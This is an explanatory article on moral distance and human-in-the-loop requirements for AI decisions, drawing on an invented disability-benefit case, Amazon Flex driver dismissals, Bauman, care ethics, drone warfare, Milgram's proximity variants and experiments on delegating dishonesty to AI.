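# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decisions and moral distance

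## What are moral distance and a human in the loop?

Moral distance is a separation between a person who acts and the people affected that makes the actor less aware of the effects on them, or less concerned about those effects. Sociologists and ethicists have used the idea to explain how ordinary officials, managers and soldiers take part in harm without much inner conflict. A decision process has a human in the loop when a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect. The phrase comes from engineering, and lawmakers and companies have since adopted the practice as a safeguard for decisions that involve artificial intelligence.

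Both ideas apply when an organisation uses software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job or a treatment, or who becomes a military target. Some ethicists argue that AI widens moral distance because no person remains in the decision. *Moral Distance in AI*, a glossary entry from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, recommends putting a person back. How much this helps depends largely on what that person can see and change.

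The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system. The person affected is the one whose case is being decided. The reviewer is the employee whose job is to check, approve or override the system's output. An override is the reviewer's decision to reject or change that output.

### One decision, four arrangements

Ruth Calder is an invented claimant. She is fifty-one, has multiple sclerosis and lives on a disability benefit. In March she misses a reassessment because she is in hospital. The agency that pays her does not know this, and in June her payments stop.

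A decision like this has stages. It starts with data, here an entry in Ruth's record that she did not attend. An official or a program uses the data to produce a score, such as a high probability that she no longer qualifies, or a recommendation, such as a proposal to stop her payments. The agency makes the decision when it commits to stopping them. It then notifies Ruth, and if she appeals, someone should review the case. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) keep prediction, recommendation, decision and execution strictly apart in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. This separation is useful because a person may be present at one stage and absent from the rest. For example, an agency may have forty people handling appeals but nobody involved in the decision to stop payments.

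Suppose a caseworker handles Ruth's claim. He has met her in person and seen how long she takes to stand up. When she misses her appointment, he phones her, learns about the hospital and books another date. But he might instead have come to dislike her, and stop her payments without feeling guilty.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch office that awarded student grants before computers arrived in the mid-1960s. Most of its officials knew the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

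Suppose the caseworker is replaced by a clerk who reads Ruth's file but never meets her. The file contains the missed appointment and a medical report from two years ago. A careful clerk might wonder whether a woman with that diagnosis had been too ill to come, and write to ask. But the clerk knows only what is in the file, which doesn't mention how long Ruth takes to stand up.

By the time a reviewer gets the case, the software has processed the file, scored the claim and proposed stopping the payments. The reviewer sees the score, a line of explanation and two buttons. Bovens and Zouridis called an earlier version of this office a screen-level bureaucracy. Its officials still dealt with citizens, but always through a computer screen or with one beside them. They filled in fixed templates, and digital decision trees left them little room for judgement.

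Lastly, the agency can let the software act alone. The program reads the attendance record, applies a threshold, halts the payment and prints the letter. This is roughly what Bovens and Zouridis meant by a system-level bureaucracy, in which the key people are system analysts and software designers. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later noted that such agencies had once employed many street-level officials and relied on human judgement in each case. The automated agency still relies on human judgement, but that of people who wrote a rule years ago and have never heard of Ruth.

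Lawyers call the last arrangement a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement, and it is the usual trigger for legal safeguards. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The version of Ruth's case with a reviewer could therefore also count as solely automated if the reviewer has only ninety seconds and cannot open the file.

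### In, on, over and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons it meant a person who must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it meant a person whose corrections are used for further training. Today the phrase may mean any or all of these.

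Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this a gate. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can prevent, modify or override the result. They call this a switch. If everyone at Ruth's agency went on holiday, a system that needs a reviewer to approve each stoppage would send no letters, and Ruth would keep her money. A system that gives a supervisor two days to cancel stoppages from a dashboard would still send them. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels puts these two designs on neighbouring steps, as if one were only slightly more automatic than the other.

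"Over the loop" is the least settled of the labels. It usually refers to people who set the rules beforehand or audit results in bulk afterwards, without handling individual cases. The manager who decided that one missed appointment should trigger a stoppage is over the loop. Baum and Laux would call both activities "on the loop". They add that people in this position act on the process as a whole and cannot change an individual decision while the system is making it, which matters a good deal to Ruth.

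When humans are out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching the individual case. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write software, describes an agent that acts alone "with occasional guidance", so a person may still be involved at times.

The caseworker, the clerk and the reviewer are all in the loop by the holiday test, since nothing happens without them. But Ruth's prospects are very different depending on which of the three she gets. The term "in the loop" describes a person's place in a process but not what the person can do there.

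Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor itself is misleading. In the robotic systems that engineers drew as loops, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends an instruction back to a motor. A benefit decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A deployer can therefore use the phrase to suggest the safety of a control loop while giving its staff little more than information. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who takes part, what those people can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect. Baum and Laux make the related point that someone who rubber-stamps cases, clicking a required "approve" on each one without real judgement, is in the loop but provides no oversight.

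The reviewer's position also has hazards. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily and miss evidence against it. Another is that the system becomes a moral buffer, a layer of technology or procedure that lets people feel less responsible for what they do. Ruth's reviewer, for example, may feel that the score, rather than their own decision, stopped her payments. The reviewer may also become a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. That would happen if Ruth's story reached the newspapers and the agency blamed the reviewer whose name was recorded beside the click.

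### Bauman on bureaucracy and distance

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman gave the classic account of moral distance in a 1989 book on the Holocaust. He asked how so many people with no particular taste for cruelty had taken part. Most of them drafted memos, made telephone calls and sat in conferences, and never fired a weapon.

Part of Bauman's answer is that modern organisations put intermediaries between people and the results of their actions. The person who gives an order doesn't experience the act, and the person who carries it out regards it as someone else's. As the chain grows longer, each link looks harmless by itself. Bauman concluded that distance not only weakens a person's resistance to doing wrong but also stops the act from looking like a moral matter, so no conflict with conscience ever begins. He gave the example of arms factory workers who celebrate a big order that saves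 their jobs while sincerely deploring massacres abroad.

Officials in a bureaucracy also judge success by how efficiently they process whatever is in front of them, and they treat a human being like any other item. Bauman thought it hard to harm a person we touch, easier when we only see them from afar or only hear them, and easiest when we neither see nor hear them. At the extreme, the organisation treats its victims as people to whom nobody owes anything, and its members then see neither their faces nor their humanity.

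Scholars dispute how much of the Holocaust this explains. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, cites Daniel Goldhagen's evidence that many perpetrators were more than willing. Other critics argue that the Nazis taught an ethic of self-control, under which people had a duty to overcome their pity for outsiders. Such people saw their victims and knew what they were doing. Bauman's account therefore fits officials who worked at desks better than it fits the men who carried out the shootings. Staff at a benefits agency also work at desks, and the comparison with Ruth's case extends only to the way such work creates moral distance.

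### Six forms of distance

*Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) applies this line of thought to AI. It divides moral distance into proximity distance, which comes from separation in space, time or culture, and bureaucratic distance, which comes from hierarchy, complex processes or "principlism", a rigid attachment to rules and principles.

Physical distance is the most obvious kind. The office that handles Ruth's claim is three hundred kilometres away, and nobody there will ever see her stand up. Temporal distance separates an act from its later consequences. A developer set the stoppage threshold two years before it cost Ruth her rent money. Cultural distance appears when people build a system around one group's habits and a deployer applies it to another group. If Ruth's relatives pool their money, a program designed for households with separate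 accounts may count their transfers to her as undeclared income.

Hierarchy moves responsibility upwards. A manager tells the clerk to close every non-attendance case by Friday, and the clerk closes Ruth's, though she would have liked to write to her first. Complex processes spread responsibility among many people, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. One contractor supplied the attendance data, another built the score, the reviewer clicked, a mailing firm sent the letter, and none of them believes that they stopped Ruth's benefit. Principlism leads the agency, which believes in equal treatment, to treat every missed appointment identically, whether the person was in hospital or simply forgot.

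Most of the other forms keep Ruth's circumstances out of the decider's sight, but under principlism an official may know all about the hospital and refuse to take it into account. Still, the young woman at the Dutch grants office who lost money because she could sew would have done better under a rigid rule. Some distance makes decisions more impartial, so the presence of one of these six forms does not show that it made a decision worse. The typology is also conceptual and does not measure how much each form contributes.

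### What moral distance is not

Definitions of moral distance differ on whether it includes weakened empathy and accountability, and this affects how to read the evidence. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab defines it as the physical, psychological or procedural separation itself, and adds that this separation often weakens empathy and accountability. By that definition, every remote decision is morally distant. The definition given at the start includes the weakening, so calling a decision morally distant requires showing that the separation had that effect.

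Physical distance alone is therefore a poor guide to moral distance. Ruth's sister in New Zealand may understand exactly what the lost payments mean, while a clerk two streets away has no idea.

Moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is more closely related to moral distance. He argued that people ordinarily restrain themselves because they expect to condemn themselves if they break their own standards. Moral disengagement is the set of methods they use to switch off that self-condemnation. They can redescribe the conduct by justifying it morally, using a euphemism or comparing it with something worse. They can obscure their own part in it by shifting responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. They can ignore or play down the consequences, and they can dehumanise or blame the victim.

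People can disengage morally without distance. The caseworker across the table from Ruth can do it by telling himself that her situation is her own fault. The developer who set the threshold may have nothing to disengage from, since he does not know that she exists. A remedy that helps with one may therefore do nothing for the other. A photograph and a paragraph about Ruth's illness might affect the developer, but they would add little for the caseworker, who already sees her in person.

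The concepts overlap inside organisations. A hierarchy makes it easier for people to displace responsibility onto their superiors, and dividing work among many people makes it easier to diffuse responsibility among them, so the same office can both distance people from harm and give them an excuse for it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura reviews, more people obeyed commands to hurt someone when the authority giving the commands was legitimate and close by. Bandura adds that the best functionaries take their obligations to superiors seriously but feel no personal responsibility for the harm they cause.

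Whether we owe less to people who are far away is a separate question in moral philosophy. Alegría (2025) examines it for the ethics of care, an approach that starts from relationships and particular needs, in *Ética del cuidado y nuestras obligaciones morales con los geográficamente distantes*. She starts from the premise that Kantian and utilitarian ethics, being impartial, seem better suited to a broad view of our obligations. Someone could hold any position in that debate and still accept that separation changes how people behave. A public agency has the same duties to Ruth whether its clerk sits next door or in another country. Calling the clerk morally distant means that the clerk understands less well what those duties mean for her.

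## Why would removing the person increase moral distance?

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give a specific reason why AI makes moral distance worse: it leaves no human in the loop. They do not set this out as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. Contact with the people affected restrains a decider from harming them.
2. A human decider has at least some of this contact.
3. Full automation removes that decider.
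4. The people who remain responsible, chiefly managers and designers, are therefore further from the people affected.

Removing Ruth Calder's caseworker makes his manager, who never met her, the nearest person who answers for the decision. The manager's own distance from Ruth may also grow, because the caseworker might have phoned the hospital and then complained to the manager that the attendance rule was catching sick people. If he never passed such things on, or nobody listened, the manager is as far from Ruth as before.

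### The Amazon drivers

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's main example is Amazon Flex, a service whose drivers deliver packages in their own cars as independent contractors and get their work through a phone app. The facts come from Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), for which a reporter interviewed former managers and fifteen drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them.

Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, had delivered packages for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years. In the summer of 2020, Amazon began sending him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates and offices were locked. Calling the customer and then driver support didn't help. Around the same time, a parcel locker would not open, and after half an hour on the phone he took the packages back as instructed. His rating fell sharply and took six weeks to recover. On 2 October, he got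 up at three in the morning to look for work and could not log in. He learned from an email that his standing had fallen too low.

Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Texas, had delivered about 8,000 packages for Amazon by her own estimate. When she found a nail in her tyre, Amazon asked her to bring the packages back. She did, and her rating dropped from "great" to "at risk" for abandoning the route. It had recovered by 1 October, when she received an email calling her "one of our best delivery partners". The next day she received another dismissing her for violating the terms of service. She asked what she had done and never got a specific answer. She stopped paying her mortgage, and two days after Christmas her car was repossessed with donated presents for her children inside.

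Villegas-Galaviz and Martin write that no human intervened in these dismissals, and in one passage that drivers had no chance to contest them. Bloomberg's reporting contradicts the second claim. Amazon gave both drivers ten days to appeal. Both did, and each received a refusal on 28 October signed "SYAM". They could also have paid $200 for arbitration, which few drivers did. They had no hearing before the dismissal, and apparently nobody engaged with what they wrote afterwards. Normandin got the same reply twice under two different names.

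Amazon disputes the claim that no human intervened. Its spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the drivers' complaints were anecdotal and that the company investigates every appeal. Amazon also told The Batch, an AI newsletter, that human managers review the drivers whom the system flags and that an algorithm does not make the final decision (*When Algorithms Manage Humans*, 2021). Former employees told Bloomberg that managers reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had their own performance standards to meet. A former support-centre worker said that dozens of part-time seasonal staff with little training dealt with the problems of millions of drivers.

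If Amazon is right, Flex had a human in the loop, so it cannot show what happens without one. If the former employees are right, a person hurriedly reviewed some drivers' cases and nobody reviewed others. On either account, neither Normandin nor Lira ever spoke to a person who could change the outcome. The case is therefore better evidence about the effects of distance from a human decision-maker than about the effects of not having one.

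The case is also weak evidence that distance caused the harm. The former managers said Amazon expected mistaken dismissals and judged it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. The people who made that choice knew roughly what would happen. A supervisor who had worked beside Normandin for years might have dismissed him too, if her own targets required it.

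The rating system is still in use. Pinto's *Delivering Precarity* (2025), a brief for the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, describes an algorithm that turns five metrics into a driver's "standing". That standing affects pay, access to work and dismissal. Amazon's *Deactivation Policy* (2025) lists failures of safety, reliability, delivery quality and customer service as grounds for closing an account. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) treats discipline and dismissal by algorithm as a growing practice well beyond Amazon.

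Pinto also writes that a British non-profit requested drivers' data from Amazon and learned that the company records how many seconds a vehicle stops at each address. Such data could show that Normandin's Corolla waited a long time outside an apartment complex without showing that the gate was locked.

### What goes with the person

A human decider can supply several different things, and a deployer can lose some of them while keeping others.

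A supervisor who dismisses Lira in person has to watch her take the news. But a supervisor can also dismiss her by email, so an organisation can remove the face-to-face encounter even when a person still makes the decision.

Removing the person also removes knowledge of circumstances outside the data, though better data can restore part of it. Former employees told Bloomberg that the Flex engineers worked hard to allow for traffic jams and apartments that drivers could not get into. Early on, the engineers gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station because they had not expected eager drivers to accept work from too far away. They fixed this only after ratings had plunged across the service. Designers can learn from aggregate results, but in this case drivers were harmed first.

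A clerk whose manager wants every non-attendance case closed by Friday can refuse to close one. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people who have to apply a rule to a particular person keep open the question of whether the rule is good, even where software would apply it the same way. One of her examples is a jury that acquits someone because it objects to the law. When a program automatically stops a payment because a score crosses a threshold, nobody has the chance to refuse.

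Removing the person also means that nobody has the sense of having stopped Ruth's benefit. The developer who set the threshold remembers writing code, and the manager remembers buying a system. The next section covers experiments on whether people behave worse when a machine carries out the act.

Lastly, the person affected loses someone to talk to. Lira wrote to Amazon that she was a single mother, that she had lost her regular job because of the pandemic and that Flex was all that kept her afloat. An apparently automatic reply apologised for the delay. A person who wants to be heard loses something without a hearing, even if it would not have changed the decision. A deployer could still provide a hearing if a machine made the initial decision, for instance through an appeals officer with real powers.

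### Knowledge as well as feeling

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, treats moral distance as a failure of knowledge as well as of sympathy. He begins with Aristotle, who held people responsible for an act only if nobody forced them to do it and they knew what they were doing. The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a blinding light and a mushroom cloud and felt the shock wave, but they did not see burned skin or dying children. They knew that they had destroyed a city, but in a sense they did not know what they had done.

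Coeckelbergh compares this with a fist fight, in which each man sees, hears and smells the other and gets an immediate response to everything he does. A spear adds some distance, a gun adds more, and artillery and bombs add still more. He cites Dave Grossman, who wrote on the psychology of killing in war and argued that soldiers resist killing more strongly the closer they are to the victim, and that they find killing easier from behind, where they cannot see a face. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas had similarly argued about ethics in general that the face of a vulnerable person is already a demand not to kill, before anyone consults a principle.

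Coeckelbergh takes a less familiar idea from Martin Heidegger. He thinks the technology shapes what a pilot perceives, so that the pilot sees a target on the screen, rather than seeing a human being and then failing to feel for him, as we tend to imagine. Something similar could happen to Ruth. Her reviewer may never withhold sympathy from a sick woman, because the screen shows only a non-attendance with a score beside it.

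In the second half of the paper, Coeckelbergh revises this picture. Drone crews spend most of their time watching, sometimes following one person for months, and their cameras are good enough to pick out faces. They see children playing football and, after a strike, people carrying out the bodies and women mourning. One veteran fighter pilot found this more "up close and personal" than combat in a manned aircraft. Coeckelbergh calls the effect "empathic bridging". He admits that it does not seem to stop operators from killing, and his evidence comes from press interviews. Later work reaches similar conclusions, though. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that operators who see the effects of their own strikes may be highly engaged morally and suffer for it. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, calls it a myth that operators are always distant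 from their targets.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin rely on the first half of Coeckelbergh's paper. The second half matters just as much to their argument, because it distinguishes being near someone from knowing what happens to them. A camera can restore much of that knowledge to an operator on another continent. A human pilot controls every aircraft in the paper, so the paper supports the claim that contact restrains harm but does not test what happens when the person is removed.

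Coeckelbergh also warns that an ethics based only on face-to-face encounters is too narrow, because it leaves out principles, public debate and the question of whether to fight at all. A caseworker who meets Ruth can learn that stopping her money would be cruel, but would need more than that meeting to decide how the agency should handle missed appointments in general.

### The ethics of care

The argument draws on the ethics of care, a moral theory that the psychologist Carol Gilligan named in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. She was replying to her adviser, Lawrence Kohlberg, who had ranked moral reasoning in six stages based on a study of 84 boys over twenty years. Women tended to score at stage three, where being good means helping and pleasing other people. Gilligan argued that the scale misclassified a different kind of moral thinking as immature. This kind of thinking focuses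 on who depends on whom and what a particular person needs, while Kohlberg's higher stages focus on rights and rules. Two years later, the philosopher Nel Noddings developed the idea further by centring morality on paying attention to another person and responding to their needs.

Gilligan wanted people to move from "the generalized other" to "the particular other". Villegas-Galaviz (2022), in *Ethics of Care as Moral Grounding for AI*, explains that software has trouble with this because it assesses a person by how well she fits a pattern drawn from earlier people. A prediction that claimants who miss reassessments usually no longer qualify is about a group, even when it is true of a particular claimant such as Ruth.

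Villegas-Galaviz and Martin take four ideas from this tradition. Relationships matter because caring for a sick parent may lower a student's grades. Context matters because the same grade means more from a school with poor teaching and few supplies. Attention to vulnerability means considering how a decision affects someone with little to fall back on. Voice requires the decision-maker to listen to the people affected because, as Gilligan put it, speaking depends on being heard.

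Villegas-Galaviz and Martin attribute moral distance to the missing human, but they do not call for a human to decide each case. Their advice is mostly for developers and deployers, who should make sure that algorithms do not remove context and should work in teams that mix disciplines and cultures. They should also avoid turning the four ideas into a checklist, because that would bring back a rigid attachment to principles.

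Villegas-Galaviz describes care as something people practise directly, face to face. A designer who will never meet Ruth can build a better form for her, but it is not obvious that this is care in the same sense. This is a problem for care ethics itself, and it is close to the one Alegría raises about obligations to people far away.

### The person may already have been distant

The second of the four steps is the easiest to doubt. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin imagine a manager who may once have driven a delivery route, understands what the figures mean on that route, and has to speak to the driver before dismissing him. Some managers are like that, but the clerk who reads Ruth's file never meets her.

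How much automation takes away depends on who did the job before. If the agency replaces Ruth's caseworker, she loses someone who knows her. The clerk never met her, so replacing the clerk takes away no personal contact, but she still loses someone who might have asked questions or refused to close the case.

Flex has the same problem of comparison. Amazon launched it in 2015 as an app, so the software did not replace supervisors who knew the drivers. The fairer comparison may be with UPS drivers, who made two-thirds of Amazon's deliveries at the time and, Pinto notes, were unionised employees. A union gives workers somewhere to take a complaint even if their manager is unsympathetic. Amazon classes Flex drivers as contractors, who have no right under federal labour law to organise or bargain. Some of what Normandin and Lira lacked was therefore due to their contracts and had little to do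 with AI.

### Distance as impartiality

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin grant that distance has virtues, since it makes favouritism harder and common standards easier to keep. The Dutch grants official who saw a student arrive by car had plenty of contact with the student and used it badly. Similarly, universities mark examinations anonymously because they expect examiners who know the candidates to be less fair.

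Empathy is also partial. According to Grossman, soldiers at close range hold back when they discover that the enemy is much like them. The drone crews softened when they saw that the people below had families and went to work in the morning. If resemblance matters this much, a decider will feel more for some claimants than for others, and may feel least for those with an unfamiliar accent or a difficult manner. Contact doesn't reliably restrain people either. Coeckelbergh mentions peer pressure, drink and hate propaganda among the things that can defeat it. Step one describes a tendency, and the best evidence for it comes from killing in war, which is very different from deciding about benefits or delivery jobs.

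Villegas-Galaviz's doctoral thesis, *Business Ethics and Ethics of Care in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends care ethics by arguing that care means attending to people's needs and to the harm a decision may do them, rather than pity or partiality. On this reading, Ruth needs a caseworker who finds out about the hospital, whether or not the caseworker likes her. This is a stronger position, but an agency that wanted to treat claimants fairly would have to find out the same things about all of them, which would itself be a rule.

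Removing people from the decision does not guarantee impartiality. Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts on how likely they are to reoffend. It was more likely to wrongly rate Black people as high risk and white people as low risk. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and whether the program is fair depends heavily on which definition of fairness one uses. But in general, if the people who made earlier decisions were prejudiced, their prejudice can remain in the data after they stop making the decisions.

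A uniform rule can also be unfair even when nobody is prejudiced. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin point out that in Spain only one student in twenty receives the highest grade. A university that simply converts grades to its own scale will rank Spanish applicants below equally good ones from countries with more generous marking.

Even so, Susienka accepts that people who have suffered repeated bias may prefer AI to decide, and she would not stop them. They would be choosing distance from particular things, such as a judge's reaction to their name or skin colour. They can still want the judge to know that they were in hospital. The argument from moral distance tends to treat contact as a single good, but a fair decider needs some kinds of information about a person and is better off without others.

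### Must a human decide?

Suppose Ruth's agency kept its software but made one senior official answer for every payment it wrongly stopped. The official reads the complaints, phones some of the claimants each week and can change the software's threshold. Nobody approves individual cases, so there is no human in the loop. Yet the official may understand what a missed payment does to a disabled claimant much better than the clerk did, and moral distance would then have shrunk without a human deciding each case.

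So if the argument succeeds, it shows that someone who can change the system must know its effects and answer for them. Requiring a human decision in every case needs a further argument about timing. The official learns of Ruth after the money has stopped, when her rent may already be due. A person who had to act beforehand could have prevented that. This matters more when the harm is severe or irreversible, so it matters far more for an air strike than for a payment that the agency can restore within days.

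Susienka gives a different reason for requiring a human decision. She argues that someone must "bear the moral weight" of a grave decision even when it is correct. She builds on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are moral agents. Someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will mean and endorses it as right in this case. Susienka argues that software cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability. An employee who merely passes on the software's output does not do it either.

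This is an argument about respect, and it would still apply if the responsible managers knew everything about the person affected. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions within existing relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant, and she wants the public to decide where to draw the lines. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. Someone who has waited two years for a hearing might prefer a correct answer tomorrow to a judge who feels how serious the case is, and Susienka does not show that they would be wrong.

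Susienka also doubts that it is enough for AI to propose decisions and a person to be able to override them. Reviewers will be under pressure to agree with the system, and layers of process still separate them from the people whose cases they handle. If Amazon's account is accurate, Flex has a human in the loop, because a manager reviews each driver before the final decision. To meet Susienka's standard, that manager would also have had to look at what happened to Lira, decide that dismissing her was right, and be ready to tell her why.

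## Do people behave worse when a machine stands between them and others?

The argument from moral distance assumes that contact restrains people. Most of the support for that so far comes from war, but psychologists have also tested the idea in laboratories. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram varied the distance between a victim and the person hurting him. More recently, researchers have let people act through a machine and counted how many cheated.

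### Milgram's learner, near and far

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, nearly all of them at Yale. A volunteer, called the teacher, tested a learner on word pairs. For each mistake, the teacher had to give the learner a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. An experimenter told the teacher to go on. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

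In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results of these versions against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Four versions differed mainly in where the learner was. Of the 40 teachers in each, 26 continued to 450 volts when the learner sat in the next room and did not cry out, 25 when they could hear him screaming through the wall, 16 when he sat close behind them in the same room, and 12 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

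The decline is large but uneven. Hearing the screams made almost no difference, and most of the decline came when the learner was in the room. Bauman thought we harm people most easily when we neither see nor hear them, so he would have expected the screams to have a larger effect.

Two less famous versions are closer to office life. In one, the participant only read out the questions while a second teacher, secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. In the other, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. He sat in the next room, as in the standard version, but only 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* quotes a March 1962 note in which Milgram reasoned that a learner who comes closer "acquires a face, stands as a concrete individual". He predicted that only a genuine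 relationship, such as a marriage, could reverse his usual results. Ruth Calder's sister in New Zealand is in a similar position to those teachers, since she cannot see Ruth but knows who she is.

The experimenter's position mattered too. When he gave his instructions and left, 9 of 40 teachers gave the maximum shock. When he let teachers choose the level of each shock, only one of 40 did, so very few of these people wanted to hurt anyone. Haslam and colleagues pooled data from 740 participants and found that the learner's closeness to the teacher, the relationship between the two, and the experimenter's distance each affected obedience with the other factors held constant. They did not find that the authority's legitimacy, which Bandura had also stressed, increased obedience. A clerk who shares an office with her manager and never meets Ruth is close to the person giving the orders and far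 from the person those orders hurt.

### Doubts about the experiments

Milgram ran the versions of his experiment one after another and compared them afterwards. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his script when a teacher hesitated. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) summarises archival work suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience and edited his teaching film to show the most spectacular cases. These criticisms weaken the famous claim that most people will obey, but they matter less for the comparison between the near and far versions, as long as the experimenter pushed people about equally hard in each.

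Disbelief is a bigger problem for Milgram's proximity comparison. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. If participants found it easier to doubt a man's pain when he was behind a wall than when they were holding his hand, belief could explain part of the proximity effect. Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data replied in Scientific American that participants overwhelmingly said afterwards that they had believed in the shocks, and that their visible distress would be hard to explain otherwise. Both findings could be right if most participants believed in the shocks and those who doubted them gave stronger ones.

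*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of recordings from 136 sessions. For each shock, the teacher had to complete five steps, from reading the question to announcing the right answer. No teacher who went to 450 volts completed all five steps properly every time. Their most common lapse was to read the next question while the learner was still screaming, so that he could not have heard it. The tapes cannot show why they did this, but if some teachers were trying not to listen, that might help explain why the screams had so little effect.

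Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes an experiment in which Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb addressed some of these problems. They randomly assigned 160 men and women to four seating arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. When the learner was in the same room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. The experimenter's presence had nearly as large an effect in the opposite direction, with 69 of 80 obeying when he was in the room and 59 when he was not.

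This is better evidence than Milgram's that a victim's presence restrains people, though most participants obeyed even with the learner beside them. Getting to know the victim a little may not add much restraint. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, by Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), some participants taught the learner before testing him. The researchers expected this to lower obedience, but the results only partly confirmed it.

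### Rolling dice through a machine

Milgram's teachers used the same shock generator wherever the learner sat, so his experiments don't show whether using a machine changes how people behave. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who act through a machine with people who act directly.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to AI makes people more dishonest. They ran 13 experiments, most of them with a task that psychologists have used in hundreds of studies. Participants watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60. People who cheat in this trivial task are also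 more likely to dodge fares and use deceptive sales practices.

In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 Americans at random to one of four ways of reporting.

| How the participant reported | What cheating involved | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting each roll in person | Giving a false number | about 95% |
| Writing rules for a machine | Spelling out which false number to report for which roll | about 75% |
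| Choosing data to train a machine | Picking examples in which an earlier player had cheated | about 50% |
| Setting a goal for a machine | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them used the machine, whichever method they were offered, and they cheated at about the same rates as people in the first study who had no choice.

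Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about one time in seven, close to the observed 15%. But they would have chosen full profit just as rarely, whereas between a third and a half of those who cheated this way did so to the fullest extent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, an announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

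The researchers' explanation is that people like money but dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows a one, report a six" has written down a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and can leave the method to the machine. The results fit this explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers.

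Suppose the director of Ruth's agency tells a supplier to build a system that minimises spending on people who no longer qualify. She has set a goal without specifying how the system should meet it. She might never have signed a rule that said "stop the payments of claimants who are in hospital", but her system does that to Ruth. The official who decided that one missed appointment should stop a claimant's payments at least had to write the rule down, so he or anyone else could have asked whom it would affect.

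### Vagueness or the machine?

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in plain English, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Instructions for the chatbot were not significantly more dishonest than those for the human, and independent raters saw no difference either.

Likewise, a quarter of people cheated when they had to write explicit rules. Comparing separate studies is rough, but it suggests that about 5% of people cheat in person, about 25% cheat when they must tell a person or machine what to do, and between 50% and 85% cheat when they can give vague instructions. On these figures, cheating depends much more on whether people act through an intermediary and how vague they can be than on whether the intermediary is a machine.

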